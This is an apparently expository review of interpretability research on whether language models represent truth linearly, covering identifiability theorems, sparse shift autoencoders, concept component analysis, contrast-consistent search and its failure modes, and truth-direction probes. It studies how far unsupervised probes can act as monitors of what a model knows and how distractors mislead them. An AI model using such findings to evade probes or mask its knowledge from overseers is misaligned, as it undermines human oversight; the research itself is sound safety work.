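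The theorem states that two models have the same probabilities if and only if the parts that affect those probabilities are related by suitable invertible linear maps. Both models then have the same effective complexity, even if one has longer activations. The parts without effect can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

For example, if we remove the token "Alice" from the vocabulary and the model answers as Alice would, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 2o. The activations (o, t), (o, t·o) and (o, 0) all give the same predictions. Alice's opinion is readable from all three, but truth is linearly readable only from the first. In the second, truth is the product of the two entries, and in the third it is missing.

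Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models share. Let s be a text and q a question added after it, such as "Is this statement true?". A model represents q linearly if

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + c

for some matrix B and vector c, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. A linear probe on f(s) can then reproduce the model's odds of answering "yes" or "no" before anyone asks the question.

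Marconato and colleagues prove that either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do, provided that the directions involved lie in the parts that affect the predictions. The diversity condition guarantees that they do. The theorem does not determine which of the two holds for a given question, and they leave open why linear properties arise.

The property also concerns the model's answer, which may differ from what the model represents as true. If a model playing Alice outputs "yes" whenever Alice agrees, the probe measures o in that model and in every equivalent one.

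Trained models seem to be more regular than the theorem requires. Two differences between token vectors can be parallel in one model but only partly parallel in an equivalent one. Yet researchers often find parallel differences when they plot the main principal components, which would be unlikely if the parts of the vectors that don't affect the model's predictions were large and irregular. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some equivalent models over others.

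The theorem also assumes that the two models' predictions are exactly equal and that the models share a vocabulary. Two separately trained models would meet the first assumption if both fitted the distribution of real text perfectly. A perfect fit is impossible if some sequences never occur, because the formula for p(y|x) gives every sequence a positive probability.

### Data filtered by concept

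Recovering concepts from a single model requires assumptions about how the activations represent them. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the data are x = f(z), where f is one-to-one and differentiable but otherwise unknown. An atomic concept is a direction a in the space of z, and its value for a given x is a·z. Data with the same value, such as images with the same intensity of red, correspond to points on a flat slice of that space.

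The researcher has a base data set and several filtered ones. A filter keeps data in which the concept has roughly the value b, so it changes the density of z from p(z) to one proportional to q(b − a·z)p(z), where q is the density of the filtering noise. The log-ratio of the filtered density to the base density is log q(b − a·z) plus a constant, because p and the Jacobian of f cancel. The other concepts can therefore have any distribution and can depend on this one.

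Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², and one filter selects values near b₁ and another values near b₂. The log-ratio of the two filtered densities is

(b₁ − b₂)(a·z)/σ² + constant,

which gives the concept's value up to scale and shift. Rajendran and colleagues report that, under some further assumptions, n + 2 environments are enough to learn n atomic concepts. Earlier results usually needed about as many environments as there are dimensions in z. The saving comes from recovering only the concepts of interest and leaving the rest of z unidentified. The recovered concepts are also unique only up to order, scale and shift.

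In this approach, each concept is named after the filter used to select the data, and for truth, a person has to do the filtering. Suppose the two concepts are the model's confidence u and Alice's confidence v. If the person selects statements by their truth but favours those Alice would accept, the filter acts on u + κv, where κ measures the bias. The method then recovers this mixture, and more data would not correct it.

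For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume that the model already represents truth linearly. They use the theory to explain why adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can make its answers more truthful, and they extend the technique from vectors to matrices. In preliminary experiments, the technique improved LLaMA's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This is evidence that the technique is useful, but the experiments assume that a truth direction exists.

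### Pairs that differ in a few unknown concepts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts instead of filters. They assume that the activation is Ac, where c lists the values of all the concepts and A is an unknown matrix. There may be far more concepts than entries in the activation, in which case A can't be inverted. But if two texts differ in only some concepts, the difference between their activations depends only on those concepts. A therefore doesn't have to be invertible, as long as its columns for the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent.

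A sparse shift autoencoder encodes and decodes these differences with linear maps, while limiting the average number of non-zero entries in the code. A perfect reconstruction alone determines the concept changes only up to an invertible linear map. The limit narrows this to order and scale, because any other linear map would raise the average number of non-zero entries. The theory requires the limit to equal the true average number of concepts that change, which the researcher does not know.

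The guarantee also depends on which concepts change together. For any two concepts, each must change in some pair where the other doesn't. Suppose the concepts are truth, Alice's opinion and common belief, and every pair changes exactly two of them. The condition holds if all three combinations occur, even though no concept ever changes alone. If only truth and Alice's opinion vary, each must sometimes change alone. The guarantee allows the concepts to be statistically dependent.

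The changes must also vary continuously in size, which rules out the coins t and o. As in dictionary learning, the sparsest description of the coins' changes can use entangled coordinates. If both coins flip in 60 per cent of pairs and each flips alone in 20 per cent, describing the changes by t and o takes 1.6 non-zero entries on average. Describing them by t + o and t − o takes only 1.4, because only one of these two coordinates changes when both coins flip.

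Joshi and colleagues tested the method on last-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The table shows some results for Gemma. The score is the correlation between each concept and its best-matching learned coordinate, averaged over concepts. The second column gives the scores for GemmaScope, a large public set of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe with labels |
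|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a word | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage is large for the simple data set with two correlated concepts. On TruthfulQA, the data set most relevant to a truth feature, it is only 0.02, about the size of the reported variation between runs (0.018). The probes with labels did much better on sycophancy and refusal.

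The pairs in these tests came from existing collections of contrasting prompts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice researchers could pair prompts at random. But random prompts from a broad collection could differ in any concept, and if there are more concepts than entries in the activation, the columns of A cannot be linearly independent. So the method may need a narrow data set or some control over the pairs.

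The experiments also used codes as long as the activation, whereas the theorem assumes one entry per varying concept. When Joshi and colleagues made the code longer than the theorem assumes, the correlation scores fell substantially but steering became more accurate. Steering means adding a learned direction to an activation to change one concept in the output. A direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects, while directions from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

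The researcher still has to work out which concept each coordinate represents. Joshi and colleagues propose steering along each one and reading the generated text. This would work well for language or gender, where the change is easy to see, but changing truth could affect the text in much the same way as changing what a character believes.

### Concepts as log-probabilities

Both of these methods take it for granted that concepts are linear directions. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, a preprint from January, try to derive a linear structure from next-token prediction itself. They assume that discrete concepts z₁, …, zₙ, which may depend on one another, generate both the text x and its next token y. The text and the token are independent once the concepts are given. Under three conditions, a model that has learned the right next-token probabilities satisfies

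f(x) ≈ A·[log p(z₁|x), …, log p(zₙ|x)] + b,

where each entry in the brackets stands for the log-probabilities of all the values of one concept. For truth, the entries would be log p(t = +1|x) and log p(t = −1|x). If the text makes it 99 per cent probable that a statement is true, they are about −0.01 and −4.6.

An earlier result from the same group expressed f(x) in terms of the log-probabilities of every combination of concepts. Twenty yes/no concepts have over a million combinations but only 40 individual values, a yes and a no for each concept. The log-probabilities of combinations and of individual values are not interchangeable, because the probability of an individual value is a sum over combinations, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the logarithms of its terms.

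The theorem requires the diversity condition and two further conditions:

- The text almost determines all the concepts, so that the conditional entropy H(z|x) is close to zero. The concepts are then nearly independent given the text, which is why separate log-probabilities can replace those of the combinations.
- The distribution of the concepts given one next token is close to the distribution given any other. The distance between them must shrink faster than 1/|log(1 − exp(−H(z|x)))|.

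The second of these is hard to accept. Liu and colleagues defend it by noting that each token is associated with only a few concepts. But the distance between two distributions over all the concepts is at least as large as the distance for any one concept. Tense is one of their examples of a concept. If "was" makes the past tense 95 per cent probable and "is" makes it 5 per cent probable, the distance is at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. When H(z|x) is 0.01, the condition requires the distance to be well below about 0.22.

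For truth, the entropy condition also limits the result to statements whose truth value is nearly certain given the text and the regularities in the data. A truth feature would be most useful for claims whose truth value is less certain from that information.

Even if the formula holds, the activations are a mixture that many choices of A and the concepts could produce. Liu and colleagues also assume that few concept values are probable for any one text. Their autoencoder has a linear encoder and decoder, with normalisation to prevent overfitting. They take the code to represent log-probabilities, where a value near zero means that a concept is present. They therefore apply the sparsity penalty to an approximate exponential of the code, so that it acts on the probabilities. They rely on dictionary learning theory for uniqueness and acknowledge that some sparse solutions may capture noise.

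A test on real activations compared the features of autoencoders trained on 200 million tokens with probes trained on labelled pairs of texts that differ in one concept. It used 27 of these concept comparisons, taken from earlier work. Across three sizes of Pythia, the average correlation was roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for the best version and 0.60 to 0.70 for ordinary sparse autoencoders. The advantage also appeared on Gemma and Qwen models.

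They then trained classifiers on the features for 113 labelling tasks, with 4 to 128 examples each. The new features often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. The new features also did better on nearly all of eight further data sets whose test texts differed from the training texts. These results support the method as an improvement on ordinary sparse autoencoders, but they are weaker support for the theorem, because the penalty and the normalisation could help for other reasons.

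### Separating concepts that are correlated

Concepts often occur together in real text. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well several methods work when this happens. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then made two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often by repeating sentences that had both. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder and supervised linear probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

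The probes recovered the concepts better than the other methods at correlations of up to 0.9, usually by a wide margin, though their scores began to fall above 0.5. Among the unsupervised methods, sparse shift autoencoders scored best or close to best, and their scores stayed steady even at a correlation of 1.0. Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this, but the condition on pairs fails for two properties that always change together. They also note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, so the steady score must have another explanation.

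More detailed measures showed that most learned features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe's accuracy generally stopped improving after about ten features.

These measures are correlational, so Mueller and colleagues also intervened on the model. For each concept value, they took the feature most strongly correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept's log-odds. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in the unrelated ones. A value of 1 means that the side effects together are as large as the intended effect.

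| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the average selectivities are below 1. The sum covers seven to nine other concept values, so a selectivity of 0.29 means the average side effect is roughly 0.4 times the intended one. A few individual features had higher selectivity, up to 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective, so the correlations cannot be the main cause of the side effects.

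Interactions between features do not explain the side effects either. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. Features can therefore act independently of each other while each changes several concepts.

One possible explanation, from other work cited by Mueller and colleagues, is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. Strong steering may also push activations outside the range where the final-layer probes are reliable. The study tests only four concepts, none of them truth, and uses sentences from an artificial grammar.

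Given the steering results, a feature's high correlation with truth on test statements does not show that the model uses it to represent truth alone. A researcher who changed the feature and saw different answers would also have to check whether the change affected Alice's opinion or the tone of the text. Mueller and colleagues advise using labelled probes whenever the researcher knows which concept to look for, but this works only where people can supply reliable labels.

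## From 2022: searches for truth without labels

For some questions, nobody can supply reliable labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for truth by its logical structure. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model behave this way.

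### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Answer each yes/no question both ways to get a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and store the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Without this normalisation, the biggest difference within a pair would probably be the final word.
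4. Train a linear probe whose output p, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that a text is true.

The training loss for one pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. After training, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and the answer depends on whether the average is above 0.5.

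The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "Yes". Burns and colleagues reported accuracy for whichever choice scored higher, which requires labels. They also described a way to choose without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, and the side it falls on means "No". But this only fixes the sign of a feature that CCS has already found. It would work just as well if the feature were Alice's opinion, provided Alice reasoned consistently.

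Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten data sets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. One model had been trained on nine of the ten data sets, so the averages below exclude it. The last column gives the standard deviation of accuracy across different wordings of the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy | Variation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, adjusted to be half "Yes" | 67.2% | 6.1 |
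| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component of the differences x⁺ − x⁻ | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS probes trained on one data set often worked about as well on others, which suggests that they found something that was not specific to one task. Burns and colleagues also put a list of absurdly wrong answers before the questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. They found that a list of correct answers had a similar effect on the outputs, so the model may have handled the unusual prompt badly. This weakens the evidence that CCS detects what the model represents rather than what it outputs.

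### What contrast pairs determine

Let s be +1 if a text ends in "Yes" and −1 if it ends in "No", and let a(q) be +1 if the correct answer to question q is "Yes" and −1 otherwise. The truth factor is t = s·a(q), which changes sign between the two members of a pair. If b(q) encodes the answer Alice would give in the same way, her opinion of the text is o = s·b(q), which also changes sign.

The same holds for any yes/no property of the question. For example, let h(q) be +1 if the question has an even number of letters and −1 otherwise. The product s·h(q) is as consistent under negation as truth is. Normalisation removes s itself, but it leaves any product s·h(q) whose average over the questions is zero.

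In the toy example, the two members of a pair are opposite corners of the diamond, because changing the signs of t and o turns x into −x. Of the six balanced yes/no functions of the four points, t, −t, o and −o change sign within every pair. The other two, t·o and −t·o, do not, since whether Alice is right about a question doesn't depend on which answer the text gives. Contrast pairs therefore rule out t·o as a rival to truth, but not Alice's opinion, o. Pairs of statements that share only their truth value would rule out both, but making them requires knowing which statements are true.

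### Every labelling fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes/no labelling of the questions. Their first theorem takes an arbitrary labelling h with values 0 and 1 and defines a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two outputs add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe's answer to every question q is h(q). A training set of 600 questions, the usual size in the 2022 experiments, has about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ labellings with zero loss, and only two of them are the correct labelling and its reverse.

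Trained probes rarely reach zero loss, so the second theorem covers imperfect ones. For any probe and any target labelling, a new probe can give the target answers at the same loss. The new probe subtracts both of the original probe's outputs from 1 wherever the original's answer differs from the target. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. The theorem requires a corrected confidence term, which rewards outputs near 1 as well as near 0. The original term would give the second pair a lower loss for no good reason.

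Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems prove such probes exist, but don't prove that a linear probe can represent them or that training finds them. Requiring the probe to be linear rules out little when there are few questions. If all the activations are linearly independent before normalisation, we can choose weights that give them any scores we like. Subtracting the averages only forces the "Yes" scores to average zero, and likewise the "No" scores. So a linear probe can't answer "Yes" to every question, but it can approach any labelling that contains both answers, and its loss approaches zero as the weights grow. With 4,096 entries per activation, this is possible for up to 2,048 questions.

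CCS does better than chance on new questions, which a probe that fitted arbitrary labels would not do. Something other than the loss must therefore favour some labellings over others. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to inductive biases, which may depend on the prompt, the model and the training algorithm. They compare their result to the 2019 theorem on disentanglement.

### Random words and a character's opinion

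Farquhar and colleagues then tested which features the biases favour. They used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5 with 11 billion, one of them trained to follow instructions. They trained every probe with 50 random seeds.

In the first experiment, each contrast pair labelled a film review once as positive and once as negative. Each text ended with an irrelevant word, which was "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well without these words, but with them the accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. Principal component analysis and clustering separated the reviews by the irrelevant word instead. With CCS, many seeds classified the words perfectly and others did not, although the seeds differed only in the probe's starting weights.

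The second experiment inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The methods now mostly predicted Alice's opinion. One such sentence was enough for Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, while the instruction-trained T5 needed several. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the final word repeats the one attributed to Alice, rather than track an opinion. Both explanations predict the same value, s·b(q), for every text in these data, so accuracy can't distinguish them.

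In the third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question. It explained that she dislikes capitalism and gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla repeated her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. But principal component analysis and clustering mostly gave the correct answers, and so did the methods on the instruction-trained T5. This experiment was the most realistic of the three and had the weakest effect.

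Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers. If a model had only a few features that resemble truth, a researcher could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing the beliefs of many different people and groups helps a model predict text from the internet. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues put the probability that CCS won't directly help alignment above 95 per cent, and the probability that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general won't at about 70 per cent.

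### Salience as a hidden inductive bias

The feature that wins is usually the most salient one, meaning the one with the largest variance in the differences between paired activations. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why CCS and principal component analysis both favour it. Let X and Y be the positions of x⁺ and x⁻ along some direction. Since both average zero after normalisation,

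Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which makes a probe confident. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the probe consistent. A high-variance direction therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, also concluded that the success of CCS comes from the contrast pairs rather than the particular loss. They showed that a CCS probe with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ·(x⁺ − x⁻). Across five data sets and three models, CCS averaged 71.1 per cent accuracy, the top principal component 73.1, random directions 63.9 and labelled probes 86.7. The directions found by CCS and principal component analysis had an average cosine similarity of only 0.17, so similar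 accuracy does not mean that two methods found the same feature.

In the toy example, suppose truth moves the activation by a distance α and Alice's opinion moves it by β, in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis returns the direction of the larger effect.

CCS is less predictable. Almost any direction in the plane can approach zero loss as the weights grow, and each such direction classifies statements either by truth or by Alice's opinion. For a probe without an offset, small gradient steps never change which of the two it follows, so the starting weights determine the result. Half of all starting directions lead to truth if α = β, but only about 20 per cent do if β is three times α. This would produce the kind of split between seeds that Farquhar and colleagues saw. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which would favour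 the more salient feature further, because a probe that follows it reaches a given loss with smaller weights.

In practice, CCS therefore relies on the unstated assumption that truth has a larger effect on the activations than Alice's opinion. Nobody can check this from the model's behaviour, because a model's next-token probabilities determine its last-layer activations only up to an invertible linear map. If t is truth and o is Alice's opinion, one model could have activations (2t, o) and another (t, 2o) and both could make the same predictions, though truth has the larger effect in the first and Alice's opinion in the second.

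### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distracting features before training the probe. In the first experiment, the irrelevant word is the same in both members of a pair, so its own direction cancels in the difference x⁺ − x⁻. The word can still mislead a probe if the model also represents the combination s·w(q) in a separate direction, where w(q) is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Laurito and colleagues cite evidence that models represent such combinations.

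Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, which cancels s and t but keeps w(q). A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages, and the normalisation step subtracts the "Yes" and "No" averages separately within each group. Every text in the "Banana" group has the same w(q), so s·w(q) equals s within that group, and the subtraction removes it. The table shows accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews for Mistral-7B.

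| Distraction | CCS | CCS, clustered | Top component | Top component, clustered | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Laurito and colleagues also found weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, and in three models they could not reproduce the experiment in which her opinion is unstated.

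Cluster normalisation works only if the distraction shows up in the averages and truth does not. If the averages also revealed the correct answer a(q), the groups would separate questions by their answers, and the normalisation would remove truth. Conversely, an opinion that the text never states may leave no trace in the averages. In the toy example, every pair averages to zero, so there is only one group and the method changes nothing. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a simulated character. It also did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On a data set of common claims, CCS had an accuracy of 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that introduced a careful professor. With clustering, the figures were 0.65 and 0.76.

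Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed CCS's dependence on starting weights by rewriting it as an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved directly with a formula. Their version matched the accuracy of the original, but its unique solution can still represent Alice's opinion instead of the truth.

Normalisation also requires that about half of the correct answers are "Yes". If the share is r, subtracting the averages leaves truth with 4r(1 − r) times the variance it has in balanced data. At 90 per cent "Yes" this is 36 per cent, and at 100 per cent truth is the same as s and disappears. A balanced rival feature could then become the most salient. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that imbalance can make CCS fail, and notes that all the training sets in the 2022 experiments were balanced.

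### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on harder data. Besides CCS and principal component analysis, they included prompting methods and probes trained with labels on an easy task, which was comparing the sizes of numbers. As possible remedies, they tried combining many probes into an ensemble and adding the labelled easy task to the CCS loss.

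In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B had to say which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. In one version, the prompt also gave a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is the most salient of the three features. They did not measure salience separately, so the evidence for this explanation is partly the same accuracy changes it is meant to explain.

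A second test used political statements with two uncorrelated labels, for factual correctness and political leaning. All methods matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt was about leaning, and all except ensembles of principal components still did when it was about correctness. Like the toy example, these statements have independent truth and opinion factors, and the methods mostly recovered the opinion factor.

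Neither remedy worked reliably, although ensembles resisted some of the distracting features. Cluster normalisation gave no appreciable improvement when the prompt included the professor's answer. The evaluation also used the true labels to choose the better sign for each fully unsupervised probe, so these methods would do no better in real use, where labels are unavailable.

Some methods were also too confident. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths problems with political value judgements, which have no correct answer, and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. A method that scored the value judgements near the middle would approach 100 per cent. Every method without full labels stayed below 60 per cent, even though some ranked the maths solutions well.

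CCS and principal component analysis did much worse than on balanced data when every maths solution in the training set was correct, as the variance argument predicts. But when every solution was incorrect, they did at least as well as on balanced data, which the argument does not explain.

Canavan and colleagues also trained the methods to detect malicious computer commands, using training sets in which 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were safe. They measured the probability that a method ranks a malicious example as more suspicious than a safe one, where guessing gives 0.5. Only the probe trained on number comparisons, which had used labels for that task, exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

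## Which conditions could single out a truth feature

Truth and Alice's opinion fit contrast pairs equally well, so a search without labels needs another condition. That condition has to separate truth from the other factors, identify which factor is truth, and determine which sign means "true". Identifiability theorems mostly help with the first task.

### Truth as a linear factor

Linear ICA requires independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, and linear mixing. Truth is clearly non-Gaussian, because a balanced yes/no factor has the lowest possible excess kurtosis. It is less clear that truth enters the activation along the same direction for all statements.

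Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence of truth directions in LLaMA-2 models. They used short statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded the activation at the end of each one. When they plotted the first two principal components of the activations for a data set, the true and false statements formed separate clusters.

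They also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They subtracted the average activation of false statements about cities from the average for true ones, using both plain and negated statements. They then added the difference to the model's activations while it judged false statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The score was 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model.

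The direction does not simply measure how probable a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, so true negated statements tend to be improbable. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on nonfactual text with probable or improbable endings did worse than chance on some data sets of negated statements. Yet adding the direction from one of these probes changed the 13B model's verdicts on false statements, with a score of 0.70. This result, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain, shows that a direction can affect a model's verdicts without classifying statements accurately.

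Some data sets had different truth directions. In the 13B model, the truth direction for statements that one number is larger than another was opposite to the direction for statements that one number is smaller. In the 70B model, the two kinds of statement shared a direction.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied the similar problem of negation. Let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximated each activation by

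x ≈ μ + t·g + t·p·h,

where μ is the average activation of the statement's data set, and g and h are fixed directions. The product t·p is +1 if the statement would be true without the word "not". For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but removing "not" makes it false, so t·p is −1. Among affirmative statements t and t·p are equal, so a probe trained only on these learns a mixture of g and h. The part along h then gives the wrong answer for negated statements.

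In Llama 3 8B, the direction g separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means every false statement scores higher than every true one.

The formula describes a linear mixture of two yes/no factors, like the toy example with t·p in place of Alice's opinion. If affirmative and negated statements are equally common, and half of each kind are true, t and t·p are independent, and linear ICA could separate them. The activation also contains p, and the three factors are not jointly independent, because any two determine the third. Searching by kurtosis would still find all three axes, since their joint fourth moments match those of independent fair coin flips.

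The researcher could even identify truth among these three without labels. Adding "not" to a statement flips t and p but leaves t·p unchanged, and p can be read from the wording. But this does not rule out Alice's opinion, because adding "not" flips that too.

Two directions may not capture every difference between true and false statements. For each data set, Bürger and colleagues subtracted the mean activation, then averaged the activations of the true and false statements separately. Two principal components explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in these averages. Adding statements with "and" or "or", and German translations, did not produce a significant third component. But the same two components explained only about 10 per cent of the variance in the raw activations, so a method that looks for the largest effects would probably find other features first. After the researchers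 removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics, so some features track truth only within one topic.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the geometry changes with depth. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements about cities almost always scored false negations of those statements above true ones. At layer 7, h explained about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and g about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent, and in the middle layers after that g explained more than h. The two-dimensional structure may therefore be transitional, with truth closer to a single linear factor later in the network.

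The probe direction also depended on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the old one.

Probes generalized less well to harder statements. A probe trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations scored below 0.65 on arithmetic with three. Poulis and colleagues did not test how well the model could judge these statements. If it cannot do the arithmetic, it may not represent whether the answer is true, and in that case the probe's failure is not evidence against linearity.

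*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compares a single direction with a full linear probe in small models. The method pairs statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and finds the direction along which the paired activations differ most. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | One direction | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|
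| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, with many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The model completed only 32 per cent of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly. Vicidomini concludes that truth spreads over more directions when the model does not know the facts. These figures support that only weakly, because the gap between the two scores grows only from 0.051 to 0.062. The gap rises to 0.203 on the mixture, which suggests that different kinds of statements have different truth directions.

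### When truth and common belief agree

ICA requires the factors to be independent as well as linearly mixed. Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that most people believe 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Truth and common belief then agree on 90 per cent of statements and have a correlation of 0.8, so they are not independent.

| Pair of factors | Correlation | Independent? |
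|---|---|---|
| Truth t and common belief c | 0.8 | No |
| Truth t and agreement t·c | 0 | Yes |
| Common belief c and agreement t·c | 0 | Yes |

The agreement factor t·c is +1 when most people are right, which happens for 90 per cent of true statements and 90 per cent of false ones. A method that allows any one-to-one mixing and requires independent factors would reject the correct pair, (t, c). It would accept both (t, t·c) and (c, t·c) but could not choose between them, because swapping truth and common belief leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

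If the mixing is linear in t and c, the ICA model is false, because no two different linear combinations of them are independent. An ICA algorithm would still return an answer, but it could not return both t and c, because they are correlated and whitening forces the recovered coordinates to be uncorrelated. The excess kurtosis is 7 along t − c, which is non-zero only when most people are wrong, and −1.89 along t + c. A search for the most extreme kurtosis would therefore find disagreement between truth and common belief first and a blend of the two second.

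Searching for the direction with the lowest kurtosis would work better. Kurtosis reaches −2 only for a balanced yes/no variable, and in this example only along t and along c, which are 37 degrees apart after whitening. A researcher who looked for two-valued coordinates instead of independent ones could separate the two factors if noise did not blur the values. But both factors have the same kurtosis, so the researcher still could not tell from this search which one is truth.

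If people believed false statements more often than they rejected true ones, the distributions of t and c would differ. To use this difference, the researcher would have to know the share of true statements or how often people are wrong in each direction.

In many experiments, the overlap between truth and common belief is probably more than 90 per cent. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose uncontroversial facts, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief or from what educated people believe.

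### Sources with different shares of true statements

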